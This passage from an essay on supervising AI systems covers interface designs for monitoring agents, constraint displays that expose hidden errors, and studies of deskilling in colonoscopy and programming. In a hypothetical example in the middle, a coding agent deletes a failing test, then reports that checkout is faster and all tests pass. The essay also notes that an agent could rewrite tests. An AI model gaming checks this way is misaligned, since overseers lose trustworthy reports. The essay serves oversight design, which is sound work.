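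As a compromise, the grader could mark a random sample before seeing the AI's points. If the AI is wrong on one answer in ten, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of containing at least one error. Marking 20 answers would take far less time than marking all 82 and would still give the grader independent evidence about the system.

Nobody has tested whether these interfaces would help people catch more errors. Faas and colleagues did not count how many mistakes the participants found, and the mock-ups were made of paper. The participants were new to overseeing AI grading and had almost no information about the system they were checking. The workshops are good evidence of how people experience such a task when they first try it.

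### Mapping an agent's work

Simkute and colleagues suggested in 2024 that designers apply ecological interface design to generative AI. A coding assistant could show its suggestion at several levels, from an outline of the program down to the finished code, and show which other parts of the program the suggestion affects. Simões-Marques extends the idea to agents, with an abstraction hierarchy of four levels:

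| Level | What the supervisor would see |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | The person's overall intention |
| Abstract function | The agent's plan and its causal reasoning |
| Generalized function | The tools and services the agent uses |
| Physical form | The data flows and code |

A supervisor would watch a live map of goals and subgoals instead of a bar that reads "processing". At some checkpoints, the agent would have to present its interpretation of the task for approval before acting. The display would also show how certain the agent was and which alternatives it had rejected. Simões-Marques argues that this design would reveal early when an agent had drifted from what the person wanted.

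The paper presents no prototype, user study or data, so its conclusion that such a display can close the gaps in oversight is an untested hypothesis. The closest evidence, from *Plan-Then-Execute*, is discouraging for the checkpoints because participants had trouble spotting bad plans that looked good.

Another problem is that this hierarchy mostly describes the agent's own plan, whereas Vicente and Rasmussen's describes the plant, whatever the controller is doing to it. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its map of subgoals may be consistent with the misunderstanding, just as the tank display that calculates outflow from inflow always balances.

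To avoid this, designers would have to map the work domain itself, meaning the codebase, accounts or patient records that the agent is changing. The comparison with a power plant is harder to apply here. Water that enters a tank must either stay there or flow out, whoever is running the plant, but no similar law constrains an agent that writes a memo recommending a new supplier. Two opposite recommendations could both be well argued, and a supervisor could not identify the worse one by checking whether an equation balances.

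### A missing test instead of missing water

The best reply to this objection is that office and software work has plenty of constraints, even though people made them, and a display could show them. They include budgets, permissions, deadlines, tests that a program has to pass, and dependencies between tasks.

Suppose an agent is asked to make an online shop's checkout faster without changing what customers pay. It looks up the sales tax rate once per order instead of once per item, which produces the wrong tax on orders that ship to two states with different rates. An existing test covers this case and fails, so the agent deletes the test. It then reports that checkout is 40% faster and all tests pass, and both statements are true.

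A display built on the constraints could look like this:

| Constraint | Expected | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 120 old + 3 new = 123 | 122, all passed |
| Charges when 1,000 past orders are rerun | All unchanged | 12 differ |
| Other features that use the changed code | Invoices and refunds tested | Refunds not tested |
| Files edited | Checkout folder only | Checkout folder only |
| Computing budget | At most $50 | $18 |

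The first row works like the bar for missing water:

missing tests = old tests + new tests − tests run = 120 + 3 − 122 = 1

The supervisor can catch this mistake without having anticipated it. The count doesn't add up, so they look for the missing test, and they can probably see from its name what went wrong. The 12 changed orders are separate evidence of the same problem. The display should also show the purpose of the job at a higher level and link each row to the relevant lines of code at a lower level.

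The numbers have to come from the test software and the record of file changes, because a count from the agent's own report would not be an independent check.

Constraints that people made are also weaker than physical ones, such as the conservation of mass, because an agent may be able to change them. For example, an agent with access to the tests can rewrite one so that it accepts the wrong tax. All 123 tests would then run and pass, with none missing. Rerunning past orders would still show 12 differences, provided the agent can't edit those records. So designers need at least some checks that the agent can't change.

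For the supplier memo, a display could show whether each quoted price matches the supplier's offer, whether the cited documents exist and whether the total fits the budget. The document check would have caught the invented references that Simões-Marques received. But the main question is whether the recommendation is wise, which the display would not show, and someone who sees five green rows might forget to ask it. The reply to the objection is therefore strong for coding and bookkeeping, where much of what matters can be checked, but weak for work that depends mainly on judgment.

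### Does using AI dull people's own eye for problems?

Even with a well-designed display, a person must be able to recognize a problem. Marot and colleagues warned in 2020 that persuasive recommendations could gradually erode grid operators' expertise, which could be catastrophic when the system fails. Evidence on this is starting to appear, most prominently from medicine.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI for finding polyps at the end of 2021. The software marks suspicious spots on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. From then on, the centers used the AI in some examinations and not in others, depending on the date. The researchers compared how often experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer,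 in the three months before and the three months after the AI was introduced.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI | 734 | 25.3% |

In examinations without the AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers think that doctors who get used to the AI may become less attentive when they work without it. If they are right, the screen still shows the same cues but the doctors notice fewer of them, much like the mill workers who recognized a problem only if the computer displayed it.

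Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote a commentary on the study, thought the study should temper enthusiasm for adopting such tools quickly. Others doubted that the AI was to blame. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also thought such experienced doctors were unlikely to lose their skill within three months.

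The last row of the table gives the doubters some support. Randomized trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection, yet the rate with the AI was still lower than the rate before anybody had it. A change in something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, could explain this, but so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The study was observational and had no comparison centers that went without AI over the same months, so it can't settle the matter, but it is a good reason to run a longer study that can.

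A randomized experiment gives clearer evidence about people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with an unfamiliar software library, either with or without an AI assistant. Those who used the AI were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill these programmers would need to supervise a coding agent. One short session can't show what happens over a career.

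The two studies describe different risks. An experienced doctor might lose a habit of attention and could perhaps recover it with practice, but a junior programmer may never acquire the skill and so would have no earlier skill to recover. Marot and colleagues recommend regular training and manual problem-solving for grid operators. In an office, grading a blind sample of an AI's work would also keep people in practice while they check the system.
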